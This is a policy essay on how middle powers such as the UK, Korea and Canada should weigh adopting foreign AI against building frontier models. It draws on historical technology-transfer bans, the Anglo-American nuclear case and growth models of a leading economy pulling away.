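# Adopting or building AI: how expectations of transformative AI should shape a middle power's strategy

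## The choice between adopting and building, and the belief it rests on

A handful of companies in the United States and China make the most capable AI systems. Every other government has to decide how much effort to put into using those systems well and how much into building comparable ones at home. The choice is most pressing for rich countries with strong industries, such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada, because they could plausibly try either. How they should divide their effort depends on how fast AI will improve and what will happen to a country that falls behind as it does, and nobody yet knows either.

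### Middle powers and frontier models

International-relations scholars have never agreed on what a "middle power" is (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Writers on AI use the term for a narrower purpose. In *The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Anton Leicht and Dean Ball apply it to nations that have substantial institutions and industry but cannot develop AI at the frontier. This usage limits middle powers to advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues drop the condition of wealth and so include Kenya and Nigeria, though few people suggest that Kenya should train a world-leading model.

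A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the group changes every few months. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) instead sets a fixed threshold, counting a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. By that test, France and Canada fall just short of having a frontier developer. Their national developers, Mistral and Cohere, train and release their own general-purpose models, but third-party estimates suggest that neither has used that much computing power. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and Schwab and colleagues treat the UK as a country without a frontier developer.

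The United States and China hold 90 percent of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI, and their companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The best-known Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI and Alibaba, publish many of their strongest models as open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can download the trained parameters and run them, and the developer cannot take them back.

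### Two strategies

An adoption-first strategy means spending mainly on getting firms, government and the military to use AI, whoever made it. Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern argue for this strategy in *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute. They say that for most purposes, a model close to the best available gives most of the benefit once it has been integrated into the work of a factory, hospital or port. They also propose a Defence AI Deployment Accelerator, funded jointly by Britain and Canada, which would pay companies to deliver AI systems that both countries' forces can use and would not fund open-ended studies. Neither government has adopted the plan.

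A frontier-building strategy means spending on training models, at home or with partners, that match the best in the world. South Korea is the clearest current example. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports a plan for 4.7 trillion won of state equity investment, of which 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run models) and 800 billion would go on training data. Participating companies have to match the state's money. The 2027 budget, which the National Assembly passed on 2 December, includes 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data infrastructure and training specialists (The Korea Times, *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*, 2026). Korea's target is a little unclear. President Lee Jae Myung promised "world-leading performance" in the budget speech (The Straits Times,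 *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*), but the plan Nam describes is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which is a lower target as long as American companies stay ahead of them.

### Two pictures of AI

People who favour adoption tend to think of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which spreads across most of the economy but brings gains slowly because firms must first change their buildings, skills and routines. People who favour building tend to have transformative AI in mind, meaning AI that changes the economy or the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The two ideas can overlap, since a general-purpose technology may well transform a country over fifty years, but the difference that matters in this debate is how fast the change comes.

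People often confuse two aspects of AI's speed, timelines and takeoff. A timeline is a belief about when transformative AI will arrive. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, which may take months or decades. One person might expect human-level AI in 2045 and a takeoff of six months, while another might expect it in 2028 and a takeoff of twenty years. Under the first forecast, a government has two decades to prepare but almost no time to react once takeoff begins. The second leaves hardly any time to prepare, but the government can watch, copy and change course during takeoff.

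The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that AI could speed up AI research. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal notes that many leaders of the frontier companies expect AI to surpass people in every field within three to five years. Other researchers, he notes, are more sceptical. If advanced models can do the work of improving models, he writes, the gap between the leaders and the followers could widen until middle powers can never close it. At the extreme, the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country. Even a lead of several years is not decisive in this sense if other countries can still resist or catch up.

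### Four questions in a chain

Whether a middle power can safely rely on other countries' models comes down to four questions.

1. Will AI progress be fast?
2. Will the best models stay far ahead of those anyone can get?
3. Will foreigners lose access to the best models?
4. Does falling behind for a few years do permanent harm?

An adoption-first strategy risks a loss the country can never make good only if the answer to all four questions is yes. If any answer is no, the country may still suffer losses, but it can recover from them.

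If AI progresses slowly, a country that loses its American supplier faces an unpleasant few years, but it has time to find another supplier, wait for cheaper copies or begin to build its own AI. The gains from slow progress go to those who reorganise work around the technology, which an adoption-first country will already have been doing.

AI progress could be fast while the gap in usefulness between the best systems and the open or cheap alternatives stays small. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, calls this gap the "frontier premium" and combines it with the speed of progress to get four scenarios. Copying keeps the premium down. Followers can imitate published methods, buy technology, profit from leaks, or train a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. Where copying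 works well, a country that loses access to the best systems can run an open-weight model on its own machines with little loss of usefulness.

How large a gap is tolerable depends on the use. The essay *Against Comparative Advantage* distinguishes between needing a good model and needing the best one. A tax office needs only a good model, but a cyber-defence unit facing an enemy with better AI needs something comparable, and so may a firm in a market where a slight edge is enough to win most of the customers. The two camps disagree about how common such cases will be, which could in principle be checked. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, expects many markets to work this way and points to high-frequency trading, where firms already pay enormous sums to gain microseconds. McDonald and his co-authors think such cases will stay rare outside a few military uses. If Leicht is right, even a modest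 frontier premium does a lot of damage.

Suppose next that progress is fast and the gap wide, but foreigners can still buy the best models. A country that has put its money into adoption then does well, probably better than one that spent the same money on building a second-rate model. Leicht separates three risks to this access. A supplier may keep raising its prices, may ration computing power when it runs short, or may cut a customer off altogether. Competition among suppliers deals with the price problem, and data centres spread across different countries ease rationing. Nothing fully protects against a cut-off, and one happened in June 2026, when an American directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and so have good reason to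 keep serving foreigners, but they add that the directive overrode that interest.

The remaining question is whether falling behind would be permanent. A country that went three years without the best models might suffer and then recover, or the leader might use those years to pull ahead for good. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, describes the second case, with the United States producing perhaps 99 percent of world output and middle powers "left in the dust" by default. Leicht worries about a slower version. Reed, who interviewed him in June 2026, sums up the outcome to avoid as a "gradual but irreversible decline". Both claims depend on certain assumptions, and nobody has observed anything like either outcome yet.

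The danger arises only if all four answers are yes, so it is less likely than any single yes, but treating the answers as unrelated would understate it. If they were unrelated and each had an even chance of being yes, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. But they are related. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors note that progress driven by ever larger amounts of computing power could produce both speed and an advantage for the leading country. A more powerful model also gives its government more reason to withhold it. If fast progress has an even chance, and each later yes has a 75 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 21 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a government should ask how likely a cut-off would be if AI were already advancing fast, which may be very different from how likely it looks today.

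The chain also leaves out Leicht and Ball's worry that income will move from workers to owners of capital, and from ordinary economies to the countries where AI is built. A middle power could keep all its AI subscriptions and still see its tax base shrink. It is hard to say whether this would be permanent, but continued access is not enough to protect a country from it.

### Why high stakes do not settle the matter

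Even if a government answers yes to all four questions, it should build only if it can make something good enough before it is too late. Someone can expect AI to be transformative without believing that a middle power can do this. Leicht and Ball, for example, think AI may bring a greater change than the Industrial Revolution did, but they still advise middle powers to put their effort into adapting models that others make.

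The main obstacle to building is cost, because it keeps growing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020. They put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at close to $40 billion. Korea's $3.5 billion, even with matching private money, is less than a fifth of that. But better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model as capable as last year's best. That has some value, but it helps little in the one scenario where being behind the frontier does serious harm.

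Governments have backed a growing number of models trained from scratch, but CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that all of them lag far behind the frontier. Some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss national model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's models. A country that builds its own models also still depends on foreign suppliers. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, so the US government could still put pressure on a national developer by withholding chips.

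A country can most easily build its own model when leading models are easy to copy and the gap to them is small, but then it hardly needs one. When the gap is wide and growing, it needs its own model badly but has the least chance of building it. The case for building is therefore strongest in between, when transformative AI is far enough off that a programme begun now could mature, but takeoff is fast enough that one begun later could not. This argument is narrower than an appeal to enormous stakes, but it is not absurd.

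Leicht adds that a failing frontier project is a political risk because it fails slowly, and ministers can meanwhile tell themselves that the problem is under control. They may also push hospitals and firms to use the national model when a foreign one is better.

### Shared resources

Adopting and building AI draw on the same budget, engineers, chips and power stations. A GPU that is training a model cannot be used to answer a doctor's question at the same time. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, notes that the electricity needed to train frontier models doubles every year.

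A government can both adopt and build AI, so the practical question is where to spend additional money. Much of what a country pays for to train models is also useful for adoption later. A data centre can run models as well as train them, and people who have trained a model are good at judging which foreign one to buy. Korea is attempting both. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*, the science ministry is redesigning its national model competition into a frontier track and an industrial deployment track, after an official conceded that the gap with the leaders had widened since April. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats national control over AI as a continuum, which seems right, because a country can also run open-weight models on its own computers, or trade something the leaders need for a promise of access.

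Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the chain. The history of earlier technologies is relevant to access and permanence, because it shows how inventors and adopters fared and what happened to countries that others refused to supply. Growth theory also bears on permanence, since it describes when a leader's advantage fades and when it reinforces itself. Strategic models address whether the advantage could become decisive. Measurements cover the speed of progress so far, the gap between the best models and the open ones, and how quickly firms adopt AI. Forecasts cover the speed of future progress. There is one real case on access to AI, that of June 2026. The policy proposals are not evidence on any of the four questions, but each assumes answers to some of them.

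## What past technologies show about inventors, adopters and countries refused access

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the most developed historical case for adopting a technology rather than inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained on their rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology across the whole economy, and that inventing it first has mattered much less. If the same holds for AI, a middle power can leave the development of frontier AI to others, provided it can still get what they make. Ding studies great powers competing over who uses a technology best, so his evidence is little help in judging whether a middle power can count on that access. Britain's attempt to keep its machines in the country and America's attempt to keep the atomic bomb to itself are better precedents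 for countries refused access.

### Ding's three industrial revolutions

Ding argues against the older leading-sector theory. According to that theory, a country breaks through in a few new, fast-growing industries, earns something like monopoly profits until others catch up, and turns those profits into power. A government that believes this will race to invent technologies and then guard them.

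Ding thinks most of the gains come later and across more industries. He defines a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, has uses in many industries and makes other technologies more useful. Firms have to reorganise first, so the growth in productivity arrives decades after the invention. He told EIG (2024), an American economic think tank, that electric vehicles don't qualify because they really have only one use, transport. *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the IMF by Wellisz (2024), summarises the claim of Ding's book as broad adoption across many sectors beating dominance in a few.

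Ding argues that a country does this faster when it has a wide supply of ordinary engineers. A new technology rarely fits a particular trade without changes. Someone had to alter a steam engine built for pumping a mine before it could drive a loom, and a few brilliant inventors could not do that for every mill in the country. Ding therefore looks at "skill infrastructure", the education and training systems that widen the base of relevant engineering knowledge and make it systematic. Examples include mechanics' institutes, which held night lectures during the first industrial revolution, and computer science degrees in the third.

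France, Britain's great rival in the first industrial revolution, had distinguished scientists and elite engineering schools. Britain had a larger class of people who could build and mend machines, and associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanisation spread through one trade after another, and Ding attributes Britain's lead to that spread rather than to its dominance in cotton. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels trade-policy institute, that he was asking only how technology would have brought about Britain's rise if technology was the driving force, not trying to explain the rise in full.

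In the late 19th century Germany had the most impressive new industry, chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. American makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles used much the same tools to make interchangeable parts, so a method developed in one trade was soon useful in others.

The third case is Japan's failed challenge to the United States. In the 1980s Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and several other new industries, and on the leading-sector theory Japan should have overtaken the United States. Instead, its GDP per head peaked in the early 1990s at around 85 percent of the American level and its total GDP at 71 percent, and then Japan fell back. Ding gives these figures in his reply to Drezner, Wei and colleagues in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise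 of Great Powers* (2025), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*. He argues that computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, while Japan's service sector benefited too little from them.

David Kang, one of the roundtable's reviewers, doubts that the spread of computers had much to do with it. He argues that Japan had a far smaller population and that its governments put off reforms for a generation, so the economy grew by only 0.97 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. On population, Ding replies that he measures a combination of economic size and efficiency, and that Japan's challenge was real on that measure. He does not really answer the point about reform. A country can stagnate for many reasons, which are hard to separate with only three industrial revolutions to study. Ding does add a statistical chapter comparing software-engineering skills and computerisation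 across a broader set of countries. This helps, and it bears more directly on countries the size of Canada or Korea than the great-power cases do.

A bigger difficulty for a middle power is that the winners in Ding's cases were mostly inventors too. Britain developed and spread the improved steam engine and the cotton-spinning machines. Americans built many of the first electronic computers and invented the transistor and the integrated circuit. The cases show that inventing is not enough, since Germany and Japan invented a good deal and still fell short, but they are much weaker evidence that a country can do without inventing. Ding also chose his countries from the world's top six on his measure of power and asked which of them would lead, while a middle power such as Canada or South Korea has the more modest aim of avoiding ruin.

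Daniel Drezner also objects that one can recognise a general-purpose technology only in retrospect. Ding replies that researchers can make a fair guess earlier, for example by counting how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. This objection is perhaps the least important for AI, since people on both sides of the debate expect it to have very wide uses. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether reliance on foreign platforms might create bottlenecks, and when a dominant country would willingly let its technology spread. A middle power most needs answers to these questions. Ding's reply covers political institutions, the comparison between Japan and China, and usefulness to policymakers, but does not address foreign dependence.

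In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding applies the theory to American policy. He writes that security officials picture a sprint to artificial general intelligence that one country will win within a few years, when they should be preparing for a marathon of adoption. His advice suits a middle power well if he is right that the race will be long. Training a broad class of engineers takes years, and firms need more years to put them to use. A government that expects transformative AI in 2045 has time for both, but if it expects transformative AI in 2029, most of the students would not graduate in time.

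### Why uptake is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest argument that AI itself will spread slowly. They published AI as Normal Technology in April 2025 and a guide to it that September. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity is, not because they think it is dull or harmless. They expect its effects to be profound but think they will come gradually, even if the models keep improving fast.

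People often confuse invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, creating the next large language model is invention, turning it into a better tool for legal research is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use that tool is diffusion. Within diffusion, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish individuals learning to use a product from organisations, laws and professions changing to accommodate it.

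Each step is limited to a different pace. Developers may improve a model quickly, but a model that does well on tests still needs work before it becomes a product people can rely on. Some products can improve only through real-world use. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades because developers had to put cars on the road, learn from what went wrong and try again. People then need time to change their habits. Institutions are the least predictable part. The authors cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

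Factory electrification shows how long the last step can take. A 19th-century factory had one large steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. At first, owners who bought electricity replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, changed nothing else, and gained little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then lay out the building in the order of the work instead of crowding the machines around the shafts. That required new buildings and managers who thought differently. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but electric motors did not drive half of American factory machinery until around 1920. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) uses the same history to argue that governments should pay more attention to the investments that must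 accompany AI.

Much of this is reassuring for a country that does not invent AI. AI as Normal Technology argues that the benefits of AI come from using it, and most of the work needed to gain them has to happen inside the country itself. The delay also gives a country that starts late time to catch up. American developers are even exporting their help. OpenAI, for example, now sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

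Two considerations make this less reassuring. First, if AI products improve mainly through use, the lessons from a British hospital's use of an American model may go to the American company, which can sell them to everyone else. Second, adoption is slow, and if a country loses access while its firms are still learning and has no good substitute, the interruption delays all the later stages too.

Some adopters also face few of these limits. The companies that build frontier models can use a new one the day it exists, without persuading a committee or replacing old software, and they use it to build the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor call this possibility recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, but they say their argument does not depend on that. They think AI is held back mostly by things outside it, such as experiments, customers and regulators,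 so a system that improved its own design would still have to wait for them. This is persuasive for hospitals, but less so for writing software or for cyber attacks, where the attacker does not need the target's cooperation.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique by oliviahelens, argues that the gradual arrival of AI's effects does not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and that the effects may be gradual only at first. The first point is right. Steam power also spread slowly, but it eventually changed how almost everyone lived. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to foresee such long-run changes. They say that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but not for computers, and that they are in a similar position. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly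 wrong. A government relying on their account should take that admission seriously.

### Britain's bans on emigration and machinery

Britain tried for more than a century to stop other countries from getting its industrial technology. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists statutes beginning in 1695. By the end of the 18th century they covered textile workers and machines, the metal trades, and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. An act of 1799 dealt with people who enticed coal miners abroad. Skilled workers could not legally leave Britain until 1824, and exporting much machinery remained illegal until 1843.

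Foreign governments had given Parliament good reason to worry. *On Early Technology Transfer*, published by ERIH, a network of industrial heritage sites, describes how John Holker, a Catholic and Jacobite born near Manchester in 1719, worked for the French government for several decades. He collected samples and tools, learned how English manufacturers worked and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France, and Parliament responded by passing more acts.

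The restrictions failed to keep skilled workers and their knowledge in England. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, memorized the design of the machinery and sailed for America in 1789. Within about a year he had a version of it running in Rhode Island. Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his cutlery tools. In an 1817 letter to his mother, quoted by Jeremy, he wrote that customs officers there asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath. He replied with a line of comic verse that placed responsibility for an oath on whoever imposes it.

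French tariffs helped draw British workers abroad. From 1816, eight years before such emigration became legal, hundreds of lacemakers moved from the East Midlands to northern France, according to *The emigration of British lacemakers to continental Europe (1816–1860s)* (Bensimon, 2019). They had better machines than the French, and by working in Calais they could sell to French customers without paying duty or the cost of smuggling. *Artisans Abroad* estimates that thousands of British workers moved to the Continent between 1815 and 1870, and finds that they contributed significantly to early industry there, in textiles, iron, engineering and railways.

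The policy also divided British industry. Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, complained in his 1832 chapter *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the ban sacrificed the people who made machines to those who used them. After 1824, a mechanic could go to Belgium and build a machine there that his former employer was forbidden to ship. The Board of Trade, the ministry in charge, responded by licensing more and more exceptions. Jeremy concludes that the prohibitions became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' great ingenuity.

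The bans had some effect. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning frame in 1769, and Slater's mill came about twenty years later. Most of the Continent took longer still to build a large modern cotton industry, though war accounts for a good part of that delay and nobody can say exactly how much the bans added. A delay of ten or twenty years hardly mattered for technologies that took most of a century to spread through an economy. But an AI model can go from best in the world to mediocre in about a year, so even a leaky ban could do harm if the technology took five years to leak out.

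AI leaks in some of the same ways, through engineers who change employers, published methods and distillation. But Parliament could not take back a smuggled spinning frame, whereas a foreign supplier can cut off a firm that uses its model over the internet, leaving the firm with nothing. An open-weight model is much more like the spinning frame, because a firm that has downloaded it can keep using it.

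AI chips are a closer match for the machinery whose export Britain banned, and they may be easier to control because a government trying to cut off supply has far fewer people to watch. In 1800 thousands of British workers knew how to build textile machines, and any of them might emigrate. Today, the Bennett School points out, many high-technology components are so specialised that only a few manufacturers in the world make them.

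### Britain and the American bomb, 1946 to 1958

People who want to build national AI models might most naturally cite the nuclear case, which involved two allies, Britain and the United States. British work in 1940 and 1941 helped convince the Americans that an atomic bomb was feasible. Under an agreement Churchill and Roosevelt made at Quebec in 1943, British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, including some at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. In 1944 the two leaders privately agreed to continue the cooperation after the war.

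Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made it a crime to share nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised. In January 1947, a small group of British ministers decided that Britain would build its own bomb, which it tested off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. In 1957 Britain began testing much larger thermonuclear weapons, which get most of their power from fusion. One exploded that November with the force of almost two million tons of TNT.

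In July 1958 Congress changed the law, and the United States and Britain signed a defence agreement the next day. The amended act let the United States share weapon designs only with allies that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain was the only country that met this condition. It had lost access and regained it by building its own weapons.

This case holds a lesson for AI, but it was unusual. British scientists were trying to reproduce a bomb they had helped to make, and William Penney, who led the British weapon programme, had been at Los Alamos. The American reasons for secrecy had also weakened. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949, so keeping the basic facts from the British protected very little, and after the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 Washington became keener to share scientific work with its allies. Sputnik and the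 British tests probably both mattered, but it is impossible to know whether either alone would have got Britain the same agreement.

France tested a bomb in 1960 but received no agreement like Britain's, and in the mid-1960s the American government held up the export of supercomputers that French weapons scientists wanted. Canada had also taken part in the wartime project, but it decided not to build a bomb and relied on the American guarantee. It is hard to argue that Canada ended up much less safe than France. Building a bomb helped Britain because it also had good relations with Washington. A middle power that hoped to regain access to American AI by building its own would also need that goodwill, and if it had enough, it might not have lost access in the first place.

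The access Britain recovered also made it dependent on the United States. It soon adopted American warhead designs, and after 1962 it bought American missiles to carry its warheads. Most British governments have thought this a good arrangement, and it gave them more influence than they would have had as ordinary customers. But their dependence is a warning for anyone who wants a national AI model for the sake of independence, because Britain is the most successful precedent.

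AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that mostly make building it less attractive. A nuclear weapon can be useful without being the most advanced. The bomb Britain tested in 1952 was roughly equivalent to those the United States had used in 1945, and the Americans tested their first thermonuclear device less than a month after the British test. The British bomb still deterred enemies because it could destroy a city. A company choosing an AI model has no similar reason to accept one that is seven years behind the best.

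A country that lost access to the best models during a fast takeoff also could not wait anywhere near the twelve years that Britain did. Even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017.

The comparison does favour building in one respect. The British had test results and designs worth seeing to offer in exchange, which helped make an agreement attractive to the Americans. A second-best model would probably be worth little to an American laboratory, but some other capability that the American government lacked might be worth a good deal.

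### The cost of not inventing and the cost of not adopting

Incomes diverged after 1800, and the gaps give a rough idea of how much each kind of failure cost. The table uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Later scholars have revised his figures, and those for 1820 are little better than informed guesses, but the gaps are too large for the revisions to remove.

| Country | GDP per head in 1820 (Britain = 100) | GDP per head in 1913 (Britain = 100) |
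|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 77 | 86 |
| Switzerland | 64 | 87 |
| Germany | 63 | 74 |
| United States | 74 | 108 |
| Japan | 39 | 28 |
| China | 35 | 11 |
| India | 31 | 14 |

Belgium, which invented neither the steam engine nor the spinning frame, is perhaps the best example of an adopter. It had coal, iron, nearby customers and British mechanics who had defied their country's ban on skilled workers emigrating. One of them, William Cockerill, began building textile machines there around 1799. By 1913 Belgians were nearly as rich as the British. The Swiss did equally well with hardly any coal. Adopting later evidently put these countries at some disadvantage for a few decades, but it did not stop them from becoming inventors.

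China and India did not adopt the new technologies on any scale until much later, and their incomes fell from about a third of Britain's to between a ninth and a seventh. China also had nothing to match the British steamships that could move against wind and current on its rivers during the Opium War of 1839 to 1842. Japan, by contrast, began to import foreign technology in earnest after 1868. In 1905 it destroyed a Russian fleet with British-built battleships. Its income was still low in 1913, but by 1990 its income per head was higher than Britain's.

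On these figures, countries lost several times more by not adopting than by not inventing. Technology does not explain the whole difference. India was under British rule for most of the period, and China went through the Taiping Rebellion, which killed tens of millions of people. Belgium and Switzerland also resembled Britain in ways that made British machines easier for them to use. Still, few if any of the countries that were rich in 1913 had failed to adopt the new technology, and many of them had invented little of what they first adopted.

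Falling behind was not strictly permanent for China, whose GDP has since grown to around 65 percent of America's, by Ding's figures. But China took more than a century to start catching up, so its recovery would reassure few governments.

This history supports an adoption-first strategy as long as adoption remains possible. The Belgians could get the machines, legally or otherwise, and Japan could buy its battleships because Britain was glad to sell them. If some power had been able to enforce a real embargo, Belgium in 1913 might have looked less like Switzerland and more like China. A middle power shut out of advanced AI, with no open-weight substitute, would be forced to go without the technology, which is a greater loss than not inventing it.

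### Where the comparison fails

Every catch-up in this history took place while the technology depended on people to improve it. Some technologies did contribute to their own production or improvement. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, machine tools made better machine tools, and engineers have long used computers to design chips. But people still had to find the flaws and think of improvements, and few could do that work. The leading country could not increase their number at will, and they could emigrate and take designs with them. If AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, the leader can add researchers by buying chips, and those researchers will not emigrate.

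Earlier machines replaced only particular kinds of work. Britain's handloom weavers lost their livelihoods, and mechanisation eventually eliminated most farm jobs, but workers found jobs that machines could not do, and over the long run their wages rose. Adopting countries shared in the gains because their own people earned most of them. No technology has yet replaced most human labour, so history offers no test of Leicht and Ball's worry that income will flow to the countries where AI is built.

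A technology that replaced most labour would also undermine Ding's theory, because the adopters he describes succeeded through the breadth of their engineering skills. Wei and Solingen ask in the roundtable whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and its self-replication could come to drive its spread. If AI can do the engineering needed to fit AI into a factory, a country with few engineers could adopt it almost as fast as one with many. That would make adoption easier for every middle power and less of an advantage to any of them. The limit would then be how many copies of the AI a country could run, which depends on chips, electricity and the model owner's permission.

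## Growth theory: when a leading country's advantage lasts or widens

Belgium industrialised after Britain and still ended up nearly as rich, partly because neither economy grew fast. If output takes 30 years to double, a country that is ten years late has about a fifth less income than it otherwise would, and it can make up the loss. If AI makes growth much faster, the same delay could reduce its income by several times as much. How bad this would be for a middle power depends on whether growth would settle at a higher rate or keep accelerating, how easily followers could copy the leader, and who would collect the income from the work AI does.

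### Why a larger economy might grow faster

Ordinary economic growth is roughly exponential, meaning that output rises by about the same percentage each year. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 2 percent a year, the American economy will still be eight times as large in a century.

AI that could do most work might change this. Today a country can spend its output on more machines but can't buy more workers in the same way, and each extra machine adds less when there is nobody to run it. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, a country could spend its output on more of them, and they would produce more output to spend on still more. This loop alone could give very fast growth at a steady rate. If the additional AI workers also improve the technology, each machine produces more than the last and the growth rate can keep rising, which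 is called superexponential growth.

Trammell and Korinek review the research on AI that can do essentially all work. They find that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, and that automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. So a country with few robots might grow less than people expect, even if its AI is brilliant at research.

Tom Davidson asks what this would mean for the balance between countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He uses a simple equation:

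Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate.

Suppose one economy starts at 8 and another at 1, and k has an illustrative value of 0.00375. The larger economy initially grows 3 percent a year, and the smaller grows less than 0.4 percent.

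| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3% | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 4.3% | 1.04 | 11 |
| 20 | 20 | 7.5% | 1.08 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 80 | 30% | 1.13 | 71 |

Exponential growth would have kept the ratio at 8. Most of the divergence comes in the last decade, so the smaller country might not notice anything alarming for twenty years. Just after year 33, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible, so some physical limit would have to slow growth before then.

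The example assumes no trade or copying between the two countries, an assumption that is already false. If growth depended only on a country's own output, Switzerland would barely be growing. Small rich countries keep up because they buy machines and use ideas from other countries.

### What could stop the leader from pulling away

Davidson raises four objections to his own argument, starting with trade. If two countries trade freely, their growth depends on their combined economy, and the larger trading bloc grows faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, and they traded with one another and had the same AI, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

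Trade would also make the leader richer. In the example above, after 25 years the larger economy alone has reached 32 and the smaller 1.1. If they had merged into one economy of 9 under the same equation, and each had kept its original share, they would have reached 51.2 and 6.4. By refusing to trade, the larger country gives up more than a third of the income it could have had, but ends up 29 times the size of its neighbour instead of 8 times. A government would choose this only if it cared a great deal about relative power, rather than mainly about making its own people rich.

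Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American to foreign output, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times the current 25 percent share would exceed total world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. This matters a lot for Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada, because in the most likely scenario they belong to the bloc whose lead grows.

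The second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch firm ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that decoupling suddenly might cut everyone's output to a third. Because recovery is quick when growth is fast, he thinks a leader might accept this loss, or decouple slowly enough that its output never fell. An economy growing at 2 percent a year takes about 55 years to make up a loss of two thirds, while one that doubles every year takes about 19 months.

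So a middle power that supplies something essential has more bargaining power early on than later. The Dutch government would do well to ask for guarantees before growth takes off, because it would have less to bargain with once the leader could rebuild the missing step in a few months.

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy the leader. They can see what worked instead of having to discover it, as Japan and China did when they were catching up. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on training techniques from American companies. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to reproduce. It included a graph showing that performance improved as the model did more computing on each question. Competitors can also take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

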